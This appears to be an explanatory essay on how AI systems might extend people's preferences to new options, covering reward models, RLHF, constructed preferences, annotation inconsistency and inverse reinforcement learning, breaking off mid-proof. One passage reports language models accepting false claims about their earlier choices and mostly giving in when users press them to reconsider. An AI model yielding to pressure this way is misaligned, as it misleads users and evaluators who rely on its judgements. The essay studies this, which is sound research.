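# Extending Human Preferences to New Options: How AI Could Do It in Ways People Would Endorse

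## What does it mean to extend a preference to an option nobody has faced?

Preference extrapolation means inferring how a person's preferences apply to options they have never faced. People do this for one another when they choose a present or speak for a relative who cannot speak. AI systems that act on someone's behalf have to do it too, because they will eventually meet situations that the person's past choices and statements do not cover. Economics, philosophy and machine learning each describe the problem in their own terms, which overlap but do not quite match.

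Ana's mother lives alone. Each week Ana can do nothing, phone her mother, or visit. A phone call gives her mother 1 hour of company and takes 1 unit of effort from Ana, counting both time and trouble. A visit gives 3 hours and takes 2 units. Ana has made this choice for years, usually visiting, and an AI system that helps run her affairs has a record of her choices.

### Preferences and utility functions

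A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is an evaluation because it concerns what is worth having or doing rather than what is the case, and it is subjective because it belongs to somebody. It is comparative because it always involves two items, so "Ana prefers visiting to phoning" states a preference but "Ana likes visiting" does not. The word covers rankings that show up in a choice, in an answer to a question, or only after some thought.

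A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the person's ranking is complete (they can compare any two options) and transitive (if a visit is at least as good as a call, and a call at least as good as nothing, then a visit is at least as good as nothing). Ana ranks a visit above a call and a call above nothing, so the numbers for nothing, a call and a visit could be 0, 1 and 4. If only the order matters, 0, 1 and 2 would work equally well, as would −50, 3 and 1,000.

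The distances between options often matter too. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring them with gambles. Suppose Ana is indifferent between getting a phone call for sure and a lottery that gives her a visit with probability 1/4 and nothing with probability 3/4. Then a call lies a quarter of the way up from nothing to a visit, so utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for a call and 4 for a visit have the right spacing. The zero point and the size of the unit are still arbitrary, so an option's utility only describes its position relative to other options.

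The numbers also leave out reasons. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A utility function can record that she values being vaccinated and that she values not having flu, but it can't record that she values the first because of the second. Similarly, Ana's 4 for a visit doesn't record why a visit is worth 4 to her.

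### Learning the numbers from comparisons

Machine learning usually gets such numbers from comparisons. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) asks the reader which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. There is no answer key, and most people would struggle to write a rule for scoring goldfish poems, but they can usually pick the poem they prefer. A reward model is trained on many such human comparisons to score how good an AI system's output or action is.

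The standard link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of options a and b, then

P(a chosen over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 0 or 1 as the gap widens. If Ana can only phone or do nothing, the model uses her scores to predict that she phones with probability σ(1), about 0.73. If she can only visit or phone, it predicts that she visits with probability σ(3), about 0.95. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction.

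Developers fit a reward model by using the formula to infer scores from recorded choices. They usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state into one number, the score r. For each recorded comparison, they compute −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the rejected option scores higher, and they adjust the model to reduce the average.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model produce outputs, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards those that score well. RLHF is now one of a larger set of techniques used after a model's initial training, but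 it remains a central way to train models on human preferences that are hard to specify.

All this relies on an assumption from economics, known as revealed preference, that people's choices show what they prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe how machine learning adopted this idea and added noise. In the more general version of the formula, a parameter β multiplies the scores. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always taking the higher-scoring option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real people also depart from their best option in systematic ways that random noise can't describe. But Ana's problem arises even if her choices follow the formula exactly.

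### A new option

A company now offers to have an AI copy of Ana's voice talk to her mother for 7 hours a week, at no cost to Ana.

| Option | Hours of company | Hours with Ana | Cost to Ana | Twice the hours of company minus cost | Twice the hours with Ana minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Visit | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| AI copy of Ana's voice | 7 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

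Every past hour of company was also an hour with Ana. The two functions in the last columns therefore give matching scores to each past option and make identical predictions about every choice Ana has faced. But they make opposite, highly confident predictions about the service. If Ana cares about her mother having company, the service scores 14 against 4 for a visit, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability above 0.9999 that she chooses it over a visit. If she cares about her mother having time with Ana, the service scores 0, the same as doing nothing, and the probability falls below 0.02.

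A longer record of the same choices would not help. The score is w₁ × hours of company + w₂ × hours with Ana − c × cost. With unlimited data, Ana's choices between phoning and doing nothing establish that w₁ + w₂ − c = 1, and her choices between visiting and phoning establish that 2(w₁ + w₂) − c = 3. Together these give c = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 2, but they don't determine how the 2 divides between company and time with Ana. The service scores 7w₁, which can be anything from 0 to 14 if neither weight is negative, and it equals the score of a visit when w₁ is 4/7. This is a case of underdetermination, in which the same evidence fits several accounts of what a person wants. Researchers have proved much more general versions of it.

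The problem is harder with real options than with Ana's, because they differ in far more than three ways. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that a language model may represent each option by thousands of features, any of which could have caused the choice. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes and a liberal arts focus, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet. People rule out the alphabet as a reason without noticing, whereas the standard Bradley-Terry model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause.

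The gap between Ana's past and the service is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it meets in use. This is a different problem from having too little data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, lists it among the questions that the classical theory of approximation, optimisation and generalisation cannot cover alone. Another ordinary week of phoning or visiting would also be new to the system, but the old pattern would still hold. The service breaks that pattern because it provides company without Ana.

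Roughly, an option is novel here if it differs from everything the person has chosen among or judged, in a way that could matter to them. It is hard for a system to tell which differences could matter. A call on a new handset also differs from every earlier call, but presumably Ana does not care. To ignore the handset and flag the copied voice, the system must already know something about what Ana cares about, which is what it is trying to learn.

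Coherence rules out almost no way of extending a person's preferences to a single new option. Many decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, hold that a rational person's preferences may have gaps provided they are "coherently extendible", meaning that one could fill the gaps without breaking rules such as transitivity. Ana's preferences meet this condition easily, since the service can go above a visit, between a visit and a call, between a call and nothing, or at the very bottom, and her ranking is transitive every time.

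A person's preferences can have gaps with no existing answer to uncover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that a person could close in exactly one way, by thinking or learning more, from gaps that could close in several ways. Some may not close at all, because the person cannot compare the options' advantages. Its example is having to say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Ana may already have a settled view about her mother and the copied voice that nobody has drawn out of her, or she may equally have no view.

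### Choosing, saying and accepting

Even perfect foresight would not determine which fact about Ana a system should predict. If the service's sign-up screen appeared on her phone late one Sunday, after a week in which she had not called her mother, she might well tap "yes". If her brother asked her the next day whether she wanted a machine to call their mother in Ana's voice, she might say certainly not. After a month of thinking about it, talking to her mother and listening to a few of the calls, she might accept the service for weekday evenings and continue to visit, provided her mother knew she was talking to a machine.

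What Ana would choose, what she would say if asked, and what she would accept after reflection can differ, so an extrapolation can be right about one and wrong about the others. We can check her choice by watching her and her answer by asking her. Checking what she would accept after reflection requires giving her information and time, and deciding how much of each is enough.

The difference is easy to miss because people disagree about what "preference" means. On the revealed-preference view, a preference is a disposition to choose. Ana therefore has a preference about the service as soon as the screen appears, since she will do one thing or the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, she might tap "yes" without having formed any judgement about copied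 voices.

RLHF blurs the line further. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have extended the noisy-choice model to direct comparisons, so a statement that one option is better goes into the same formula as an act of choosing. A person who compares two answers on a screen is judging them, often when the text was written for somebody else, and the resulting score then steers what a system does. The formula does not address the empirical question of whether people who would say "a" would also choose "a", or be content with "a" a year later.

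Reflection can change both what a person chooses and what they say they prefer. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it does little harm. This person buys cigarettes and would say, if asked, that smoking is worth it, but with accurate beliefs they would not smoke. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should serve the preference they have now or the one they would have if better informed. An idealised preference is what a person would prefer under improved conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. Endorsement is the person's own acceptance of an extrapolation as right for them, and there is much dispute about when it counts.

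Some experimenters have begun to measure predictive accuracy and endorsement separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how well their models predicted people's held-out choices about moral dilemmas and films, and separately asked whether participants endorsed the predictions. Letting participants correct the model's inferences about them improved both measures, but the researchers call only the gain in endorsement consistent. It would be unwise to use either measure as a stand-in for the other.

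### Why reach makes the problem larger

De Font-Reaulx calls predicting the rest of someone's values from a limited sample the "value generalization problem". For example, De Font-Reaulx would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had occasion to show this, say by running away from one. An AI system could accurately learn all the values a person has communicated and still not know how that person values everything else.

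This problem hardly matters for a narrow system. Spotify can recommend a band that a listener has never heard because it has data on many other listeners and only the next song is at stake. The approach works less well for choices that depend on one person's circumstances, and it fails for outcomes with no precedent because there are no reactions from other people to use. De Font-Reaulx argues that these cases become more common as systems become more capable, since a system that can influence more outcomes has to value more of them correctly, and people have already judged a smaller share of them.

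Personal agents have moved some way in that direction. In *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Forlini (2026) reported in December that OpenAI had opened its Dots assistant, previously limited to a $100 plan, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Depending on which accounts the user connects, Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without being asked. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises that its rival agent acts on details a person mentioned only once. For example, it can suggest a menu for a dinner party and recall the guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations.

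One remark about a friend's diet is weak evidence for choosing a menu, but a poor menu does little harm. With the same access to email and money, the agent can also make decisions where a mistake does more harm, such as how to word a refusal to a relative or whether to buy Ana's mother a subscription to the voice service. Fast Company Middle East reports that Muse seeks the user's approval before it sends an email, buys something or takes another sensitive step, and that it keeps a full record of its past and planned actions. The user can therefore refuse an action based on a bad extrapolation. Approval helps less with omissions, because if the agent wrongly infers that Ana would hate the voice service and never mentions it, she has nothing to approve or refuse.

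## Do people have preferences about options they have never met?

If an AI system asks Ana whether she wants a copy of her voice to call her mother, she will probably answer, even if she had no view until it asked. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, so it depends partly on how the question is asked. Psychologists have studied such preferences for more than fifty years, mostly with options far less strange than a copied voice.

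### Two bets and two rankings

One bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are $3.95 and $3.94. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) calls the first a P bet, for its high probability of winning, and the second a $ bet, for its large prize. In the study, 173 male undergraduates saw pairs like this one and said which bet they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

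A student who would rather play the P bet should ask at least as much for it as for the $ bet. But 127 of the 173 students later put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. Students rarely chose the $ bet and then put a higher price on the P bet, and 144 never did. Students who contradicted themselves had rated their original preferences as strong as other students had, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

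Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but don't adjust far enough. A P bet needs little adjustment, so its price comes out about right. On average, the students asked for 7 cents less than the P bets were worth and $3.56 more than the $ bets were worth. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, and they give the odds more weight.

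Random slips cannot produce this pattern. Suppose a student truly prefers the P bet with probability p, and that choices and prices each misreport the true preference at some fixed rate. Let a be the share of cases where the P bet wins both tasks and d the share where the $ bet wins both. Let b be the share where the student chooses the P bet but prices the $ bet higher, and c the share with the opposite mismatch. The error rates then cancel, leaving

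p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The students' answers gave a = 0.085, b = 0.425, c = 0.031 and d = 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. No value of p fits, because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25. Even at p = 0.5, the closest fit, slips would make the two mismatches equally common, but one made up 42.5% of cases and the other 3.1%.

Real money reduced the effect but did not remove it. When 14 students played for cash and answered each question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, six always reversed and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the game to a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people, seven of them dealers, played with their own money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). Players chose the P bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they priced the $ bet higher.

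The experimenter in the cash study also interviewed 11 of the students and urged them to resolve the contradiction. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave in only after seeing how a trader could exploit them by selling them the $ bet at the high price they had set, swapping it for the P bet they preferred, buying that back at the lower price they had set, and starting again. Two refused to change either answer and insisted that both reflected their true feelings. Since the experimenter pressed harder whenever a student resisted, the changed answers are weak evidence that the students already had a settled ranking.

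### Opinions that come and go

Survey answers are unstable in a different way. The political scientist Philip Converse studied a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later. If they had answered by flipping a coin, about 10 in 20 would have.

*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the long argument that followed. The correlation between people's answers two years apart was only 0.3 to 0.5, and over four years it was typically just as high. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have lowered it. Converse proposed that some people held fixed opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. This model almost perfectly fitted a question about the roles of government and private business in power and housing, and it fitted the other questions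 approximately. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.

Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson reanalysed the same data and mostly blamed imprecise questions. Smith thinks both sides made too sharp a distinction, because many people have weak or confused feelings about an issue, or form a sincere opinion on the spot. But there is separate evidence that some answers don't reflect a real opinion. Offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raises the share of people who pick it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In one study that Smith describes, 14% to 47% of the people who could not define a term in a question gave an opinion on it anyway.

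### Prices from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) report six experiments in which an irrelevant number, or anchor, changed what people thought something was worth. In one, students considered whether they would buy various products at a price taken from their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. For a bottle of 1998 Côtes du Rhône, students with numbers in the bottom fifth offered $8.64 on average, and those in the top fifth offered $27.91. Social security numbers have nothing to do with taste in wine, so the two groups presumably liked the wine equally.

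Later offers were consistent with the first. People who started with a high offer kept making high offers, but they still offered more for a better product or a larger quantity. Anyone who saw only the later offers could draw an orderly demand curve and conclude that the buyers had stable values. The buyers did value some products more than others, but the overall level of their offers came from an accident.

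### Why new options are more exposed

Someone who has often made an ordinary choice, such as whether to take a small bet or which bottle of wine to buy, can remember what they did and whether they regretted it. With a novel option, they have to form a judgement from whatever considerations come to mind, and how the question is asked affects which ones do.

Ana has never had to divide her combined weight of 2 between her mother's company and her own time with her mother. She may have a division in mind that the system cannot detect, or she may never have made one. Suppose a sign-up page emphasizes her mother's lonely evenings, and Ana puts 1.5 on company as a result. The service then scores 7 × 1.5 = 10.5, well above the 4 for a visit. If her brother instead asks whether she wants a machine to impersonate her, she might put only 0.4 on company, and the service would score 7 × 0.4 = 2.8.

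Research on surveys somewhat supports this. Smith lists several things that go with consistent answers, including an issue's closeness to everyday life and its importance to the person. Converse found much more stable answers among people who had raised an issue unprompted. In later studies, Ariely and colleagues found that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

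However, familiarity does not reliably protect people. In the 2003 experiments, the anchor's effect did not shrink as people gained experience of a good. Experience probably helps only if it has made the person weigh the considerations that the new option separates. Ana has learned a lot about effort from years of deciding whether to visit or phone, but very little about company without her.

### What is in the data that trains AI systems

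RLHF depends on people's judgements of text, often on questions they have never considered. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether these judgements are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They place annotations, the ratings people give for training or evaluation, on a scale from non-attitudes, which carry no information about values, through constructed preferences, which carry some, to genuine preferences, which carry the most. They treat confusion about the task as a separate measurement failure.

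In their first test, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for changes over time in the scores people gave chatbot responses in the PRISM dataset. Of 683 pairs of very similar items, each pair rated by one person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 of these, the person had scored the same response to the same prompt from the same model twice. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement failures and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

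These proportions describe only the answers that changed, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on their judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about, say, a greeting. The overall rate of inconsistency is uncertain too. In the main count, 20% of similar pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, but the rate was about 55% in a check on a much wider pool.

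The second test measured the effects of wording in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request to an AI system is from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 100 annotators' ratings within seven pairs of similar requests, which gave 673 usable comparisons. Three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. For these pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of comparisons and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One annotator rated a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The average rating for that pair also fell from 79.6 to 64.7, so the rewording lowered ratings overall, and collecting more ratings of the first version would not correct for that.

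Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the labels that developers would use. They measured each annotator's consistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of their ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

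Requests within a theme are not equally harmful, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests about self-harm from severe ones can look less consistent than one who scores them all at 90. The 18.6% figure is therefore not the share of labels that are wrong. In simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The result shows that a small panel's verdicts depend heavily on who is on it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering for consistency would produce better reward models.

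### Swapping people's choices

In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly replace what a person chose and see whether the person notices. In the original version, participants picked the more attractive of two faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to the kind of comparison used in RLHF. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, they next saw the response they had rejected, presented as their choice, and had to explain why it was better. They could not see the response they had actually chosen.

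Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had picked an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be linked with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

In 42 of the 200 cases (21%), people explained their choice by pointing to something only the swapped-in text contained. In 69 cases (34.5%), they described the text they had originally chosen, although they reported nothing wrong. This suggests that some people who missed a swap still remembered what they had liked. Most of the other explanations were too vague to trace to either text.

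Someone can also have a preference and still fail to notice a swap. They may choose for a good reason, forget the details a second later, and choose the same way on seeing both texts again. Wu did not show participants the same pair twice, so we don't know how many would have repeated their choice. The experiment is strong evidence that people's explanations can be unreliable records of their choices, but weaker evidence that the choices were arbitrary. In earlier experiments, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps that reversed their moral attitudes. This suggests that existing views help people notice them, although the designs differed.

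Wu also tested whether language models would be safer judges. Fifteen models compared responses and were then wrongly told which one they had preferred. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. Some relied on their own written reasoning to catch the error. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When a user correctly stated the model's choice but pressed it to reconsider, the median acceptance rate across the 13 models with valid data was 91.4%. These models are older than today's best, so current rates may differ.

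A third experiment measured how unreliable labels affect reward models. Wu deliberately reversed some of the labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons and trained two small reward models on the result. For one model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. For the other, this took about 33%. Yet with 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons harmed the models far more than reversing the clearest 30%. This is worrying because people's preferences are probably least settled when the options are close. Commercial reward models are usually much larger and may be less affected by errors.

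### What a constructed answer still tells us

These results don't show that people lack preferences in general. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to be close in value, and a student who wavers between two bets worth about $4 would surely take either over a bet worth 10 cents. Most of the reworded requests in PluriHarms got similar ratings. Even in the wine experiment, people consistently offered more for what they thought was better. People can have stable preferences about familiar attributes, such as less effort for the same result, even when their judgment of a whole new option is unstable.

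A constructed preference can also draw on considerations that the person really has. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts, and accept that a developer could reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 75% corresponds to a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. But that score can depend partly on the mix of wordings in the questionnaire. If the annotator always picks A under one wording and picks it half the time under another, an even mix of the two gives 75%, while a questionnaire that mostly uses the second gives a figure closer to 50%.

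Survey researchers have ways to tell these cases apart, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend them for AI training data.

| Test | What to compare | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Answers to the same question at different times | No stable view, or a careless answer |
| Rewording | Answers to questions with the same meaning | A view built from whatever the wording brings to mind |
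| Order | Answers when the options swap places | A shortcut based on position |
| Related questions | Answers to different cases involving the same value | No settled position on that value |
| Prediction of behaviour | What the person says and what they later do | An answer that does not guide action |

Basic checks of consistency are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would add $250. They suggest leaving at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that people cannot recall their earlier score.

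A person can pass these tests without having had a preference beforehand. The students in the wine experiment gave orderly answers to related questions because each had started from an arbitrary number. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes preferences as malleable before a first decision and largely fixed afterwards. To detect this effect, a researcher has to vary the first question between people, because someone who is asked again may just repeat their first answer. Two annotators can also each be consistent while understanding a word differently, for example if one always reads "helpful" as informative and the other reads it as comforting.

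People can also fail a test because their beliefs about an option changed, even if their values did not. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Which route someone prefers depends on how well they think the car drives. In their human study, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed the preferences they gave. Similarly, if Ana rejects the voice service on Monday and accepts it on Friday, her values may be the same, but she may have learned in between that the service tells her mother it is a machine.

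Predicting behaviour is the hardest test to apply to a new option, because there is no behaviour to observe yet. A trial month would provide some, but using the service might also change what Ana wants from it.

### When there is no answer to recover

Suppose Ana understands the service and her beliefs about it stay the same, yet she accepts it under one fair description and rejects it under another. The simplest explanation is that she has no stored ranking of the service against a visit. A system that predicts "yes" then helps to form her preference, by choosing how to describe the service or by deciding for her without asking, rather than uncovering one she already had. The first answer may also last. Wu cites experiments in which people who wrongly believed they had chosen a face favoured it in later choices.

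The system can still be right or wrong about part of what Ana wants. She may be quite sure that she wants her mother to have more company, that she does not want her mother deceived, and that she will keep visiting. Those commitments rule out some versions of the service and favour others, however anyone words the question. An extrapolation that respects them recovers that part of what Ana wants, but it creates the rest, which is how much she values an hour of company for her mother when she is not there herself.

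## What can a machine learn about wants from choices alone?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function, which scores what a system does in each situation, and the system learns to behave in ways that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function for Ana would be very useful for extrapolating her preferences because it would score weeks unlike any she has lived through, which the record of her visits doesn't cover.

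The method can work well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey it alongside a branch of economics that independently developed similar mathematics. They describe what they believe is the method's largest published use, in which researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps. The researchers inferred from the trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and using the function improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But unlike Ana's voice service, a new route through a city consists mostly of familiar parts.

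### Three explanations of one record

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits any explanation of behaviour into two parts. One is a reward function R, which represents what the person wants. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. A policy π describes what the person does in every situation. The pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

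They then assume the observer already knows π completely, so it can predict the person perfectly and has nothing left to learn by watching. Even so, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, they choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is. Perfect knowledge of what someone does therefore doesn't rule out any account of what they want.

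Suppose Ana visits her mother in ordinary weeks and phones when she is ill. At least three simple explanations fit.

| Explanation | Ana's rewards | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for what she actually does in that kind of week, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 for what she actually does in that kind of week, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
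| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed schedule and ignores rewards |

All three produce the same visits and calls. The reversal in the middle row also works on more sensible explanations. Whatever Ana's true planner p and reward function R are, there is a reversed planner, −p, that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Applying −p to −R therefore gives the same behaviour as applying p to R. Under the reversed explanation, Ana hates seeing her mother but plans so badly that she keeps seeing her.

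A system that only imitates Ana could ignore all this, but one that uses the inferred rewards to do something she has not done could not. Regret is the gap between the best result available and the result the system gets. With the earlier utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for a call and 4 for a visit, a system that phones on Ana's behalf has a regret of 3. If her true utilities are the negatives of these, doing nothing is best and phoning has a regret of 1. The two regrets add up to 4 for every option, so the system's regret is always at least 2 under one of the two sets of utilities. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues: for every policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible.

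Watching Ana in more situations would not settle the matter, because each new choice fits the reversed explanation as well as the true one.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

Any set of observations fits many theories, and scientists usually respond by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference does not rule out the claim that Ana is trying and failing to avoid her mother, even though the claim looks absurdly complicated.

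They measure something's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Their argument has three steps.

1. Any pair that fits the person also yields the policy, because a program can run the planner on the reward function. A pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. One such instruction is "give 1 to the action the policy takes and 0 to the rest".
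3. The complexity of each of these explanations is therefore at most K(p, R) + c, where (p, R) is the simplest pair that fits and c is a small constant.

The reversed pair adds only a couple of minus signs, so K(−p, −R) also differs from K(p, R) by at most c. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the one-character program "0" outputs the true pair and every other pair takes pages of code. The result holds for languages that can express basic operations briefly, such as negating a number or finding the largest of several, as ordinary programming languages can.

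Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the three in the table. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their main argument is that a true account of a person has to include the size of every bias. For the wine experiment, a full account of one student would have to give the strength of the social security number's effect on that student's bids, and explain why such effects seem stronger for chocolate than for wine. The "rational" explanation in the table needs neither, because it assumes that the student bid exactly what they wanted to bid.

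People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two sensible observers can divide the same behaviour differently into wants and errors, they must be relying on something besides the behaviour. This makes the conjecture plausible, but the result about reversed wants does not depend on it.

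### What an assumption about people adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them.

Most reward models use the noisy-choice formula σ(β(r(a) − r(b))). Developers take β to be positive, which assumes that people choose what they want more often than what they don't. This assumption is hard to object to, but no number of choices could establish it, because if we reverse the sign of β and of every score r, the minus signs cancel and every probability stays the same.

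The assumption can still fail in some cases. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) describes a guest who keeps eating chips while wishing to stop, and a host who takes this as a request for more. To analyse such cases, the paper treats the preferences of the long-run, deliberating self as the person's actual preferences, and the impulsive self as an obstacle to them. That is also a normative assumption. It seems right for chips, but I doubt everyone would accept it for, say, an impulsive decision to drop work and drive to see one's mother.

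Assumptions do not have to be exactly right to be useful. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong the noisy-choice formula can be before it misleads. In the setting where the system observes the person, the inferred rewards still recommend the right behaviour if the person takes every action at least sometimes and the best one most often. Ana could therefore be much more erratic than the formula implies without causing an error. Ranking every course of action correctly, rather than just identifying the best, requires the formula to be right about everything except β. The guest who usually takes another chip fails even the weaker condition.

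Economists sometimes do the opposite, by assuming what people want and inferring what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed about their chances with each kind of serve. This worked because the researchers could safely assume that the servers wanted to win.

### When the same action leads somewhere else

Even if we grant the assumptions, so that the system knows exactly how Ana turns wants into choices, her choices can still fit several different sets of wants, and the differences between them matter once the world changes.

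When Ana phones her mother, her mother answers half the time, and otherwise Ana leaves a message. Ana can't know in advance which will happen. Suppose not calling is worth 0 to her. A conversation and a message might each be worth 1, because she mainly wants her mother to know she called. Or a conversation might be worth 3 and a message −1, because talking to a machine makes her feel worse than not calling. A call is worth 1 on average in both cases, so both predict the same decisions about phoning. Then her mother's phone breaks, and every call goes to voicemail. A system that phones on Ana's behalf now gives her something worth 1 in the first case, but in the second it gives her something worth −1, which she would rather it didn't do.

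Skalse and Abate prove a general version. Let T₁(s, a) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes of action a in situation s in the old environment, and T₂(s, a) the probabilities in the new one. Take any reward function R₁, and pick any number r(s, a) for each situation and action. Then there is another reward function R₂ with two properties:

- In the old environment, R₂ gives every action in every situation the same average reward as R₁.
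- In the new environment, R₂ gives an action the average reward r(s, a) wherever T₁(s, a) and T₂(s, a) differ.

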